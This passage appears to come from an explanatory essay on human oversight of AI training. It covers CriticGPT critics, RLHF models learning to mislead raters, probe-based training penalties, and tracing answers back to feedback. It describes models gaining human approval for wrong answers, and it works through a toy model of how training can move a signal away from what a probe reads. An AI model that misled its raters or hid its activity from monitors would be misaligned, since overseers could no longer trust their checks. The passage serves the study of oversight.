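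CriticGPT also invented bugs. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include both a real bug and an imaginary or trivial one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + m × number of passages criticized

A larger m selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have meant repeating the whole training process.

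Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught far more bugs than contractors working alone and about as many as CriticGPT alone. They included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT but more than contractors without its help. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they mostly filtered its output, which is valuable but doesn't help with bugs CriticGPT misses.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The gap shows that critics can find errors in real training data, but it overstates how much critics help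 people notice those errors. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, which were probably worse than average, and the critique may have persuaded some reviewers.

McAleese and colleagues assume that better reviews lead to a better model, but the experiment didn't test this. They also warn that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels, much like the hint that misled all five trainers in the earlier example.

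### Critics since 2025

More recent work shows why these results may not carry over to every kind of help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from a system that was usually but not always right. In one, everyone could check the answers online, and some also got research guidance from GPT-4, which had written the answers. The paper concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is not easy. Its title suggests one reason: people who expect an answer to be right may look for support instead of errors. Guidance from the model under review also lets that model influence where they look.

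Evaluating critics is hard because it requires answers with known errors. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides such answers and notes that accurately labeling errors in long chains of reasoning is slow and expensive. Inserting errors by hand, as OpenAI's contractors did, is a partial substitute, but those errors can differ from the ones models make naturally.

Some developers remove humans from the process. *DeepCritic* (2025) describes critics as a way to supervise models automatically, with the critique going back to the model that wrote the answer. This avoids the cost of human feedback, but premises 2, 3 and 5 no longer apply because they are about what people do.

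Other systems have people write the critique. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a model drafts a description of a video, a person criticizes the draft, and the model uses the critique to write the final version. A good critique has to be accurate, cover every error, and explain how to fix each one. People can do this because they can watch the video. This division of labor makes sense when the trainer can still see what is wrong, but it helps much less with a proof that the trainer can't follow.

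### When approval is the goal

A model can learn to make any reason a trainer sees more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using signals meant to reflect human approval, raised approval of wrong answers by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks, with little gain in correctness. On the reading questions, the model wrote an argument for each answer, so training could make the argument more convincing without improving the answer.

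That evidence is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs might explain much of the result, because they made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. The incentive is plausible, as the robot hand shows, but it's unclear how strongly it affects ordinary training.

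### Training on the displayed reasons

If written reasons are unreliable, developers could read the reasons from inside the model instead. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, might detect, for example, that the model is making up a fact. A trainer could object to this, and the training program could penalize the activity the probe detects. Researchers disagree about whether this is wise, because the model might learn to hide the activity from the probe and keep making up facts.

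A toy model shows how. Suppose the model's task requires a signal of strength 1, which it can carry in two internal quantities, a and b. The probe reads only a, and training minimizes

loss = (a + b − 1)² + λa²

The first term measures how badly the model does its task, and the second is the penalty. At the start, a is 1 and b is 0, so the probe reads 1. However large λ is, training can reduce the loss to zero by moving to a = 0 and b = 1. The probe then reads 0 and the display shows nothing wrong, but the model's output is unchanged. The correction therefore fails premise 4, and it also makes premise 1 false. Without the penalty, the probe would still have worked as a warning.

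Opponents conclude that developers should use such tools only to inspect the finished model, not during training. A similar worry applies to concept bottleneck reward models, since a chatbot trained on a displayed "truthfulness" score could learn to raise the score without becoming more truthful.

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by Goodfire, a company that develops tools for understanding models' internals, makes the opposite case. It argues that developers now train a model, test it, and guess what to change, when they could watch what it learns from each training example and intervene. In its illustration, a model trains on math solutions written in pirate talk, and ordinary training teaches it both the math and the pirate talk. Goodfire breaks each update to the model into labeled parts, so that a trainer's comment such as "stop talking like a pirate" could be matched with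 the parts to leave out, which would give a developer much more to work with than a thumbs down.

Goodfire agrees that crude versions fail. If a developer just deletes the pirate part of each update, the model finds another way to learn it, much as the toy model moved its signal from a to b. The company says better methods avoid working against what the training data teaches. To reduce made-up facts, it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the result as a reward. Training can't directly change the copy's internal activity, so moving the signal from a to b inside the trained model no longer helps. The model could still learn to write falsehoods that the copy doesn't recognize. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens (short pieces of text) of training, and that the probe could still detect made-up facts in the trained model.

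This result contradicts the claim that training on a probe must ruin it. But it comes from one company and covers one kind of error, and made-up facts may be easier to remove than behavior that raises the model's score on its task. In the toy model, the penalty fails because the task depends on the signal. If the model could do the task equally well without the signal, removing it might be the easier change.

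Another argument is that if the correction changes only how a system ranks possible plans, and not how it represents the facts, training creates no direct incentive to distort the representation that the tool reads. Current language models don't separate these two functions. Even a system that did could find by chance a deceptive plan that the tool misses, be rewarded for it, and repeat it.

Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. The training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while tests of a finished model can be slow and thorough. This seems reasonable, but it works only if the two sets of tools fail in different ways. Goodfire acknowledges that many of the tools depend on the same assumptions about how networks store information, and that its proposals would need extensive testing before anyone used them on the most advanced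 models.

### Tracing an answer to earlier feedback

A trainer who can't evaluate a model's reasoning may still be able to evaluate the feedback that shaped it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to trace a bad answer to the human comparisons that may have led to it.

The method uses the reward model, which scores each reply with a weighted sum of internal features. In each comparison, the difference between the preferred and rejected replies' features gives the direction in which the rater's choice pushed the reward model. The program searches for comparisons whose differences have a weighted average equal to the features of the bad answer. It starts with the closest comparison and adds more until such an average exists.

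Suppose a reply about a drug is wrong but scores highly, and that it has a value of 2 for confidence and 1 for detail. (Real features don't come with names, and there are far more of them.)

| | Confidence | Detail | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison A, where a rater chose a confident reply over a hesitant one | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Comparison B, where a rater chose a detailed reply over a short one | 1 | 2 | 2 |
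| Average of A and B | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| The wrong reply | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

The reward model here gives confidence a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 0.5. The average matches the reply's features, so it also matches the reply's reward. If no average matches exactly, the program uses the closest possible average, and the explanation is only approximate.

Liu and colleagues use the result for automatic repair. They first retrain the reward model to unlearn the comparisons. Then they adjust the language model to score well on the new rewards where its answers were bad, while keeping it close to its old behavior elsewhere. They report that this improves the trained model.

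This method doesn't show the comparisons to a human trainer, but doing so could be worthwhile. In the example, both raters may have made good choices, since a confident and detailed reply is often better. Automatic unlearning would weaken those lessons everywhere. A person could instead keep both comparisons and add a new one in which a careful reply beats a confident error. If a rater had clicked the wrong reply, the person could correct the label.

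A traced comparison has an unusual strength as a reason, because the trainer can read it and judge whether the choice was right. Its fidelity is less certain, because the calculation shows only that the comparisons can account for the reward. Other sets of comparisons might account for it equally well, and the reward might not have been lower without the traced ones. A developer could check by retraining the reward model without them. Tracing also starts only after something has identified the answer as bad. Liu and colleagues used other reward models for this, with a threshold based on human evaluations, so an error that those models and the human evaluators both rated highly would never be traced.
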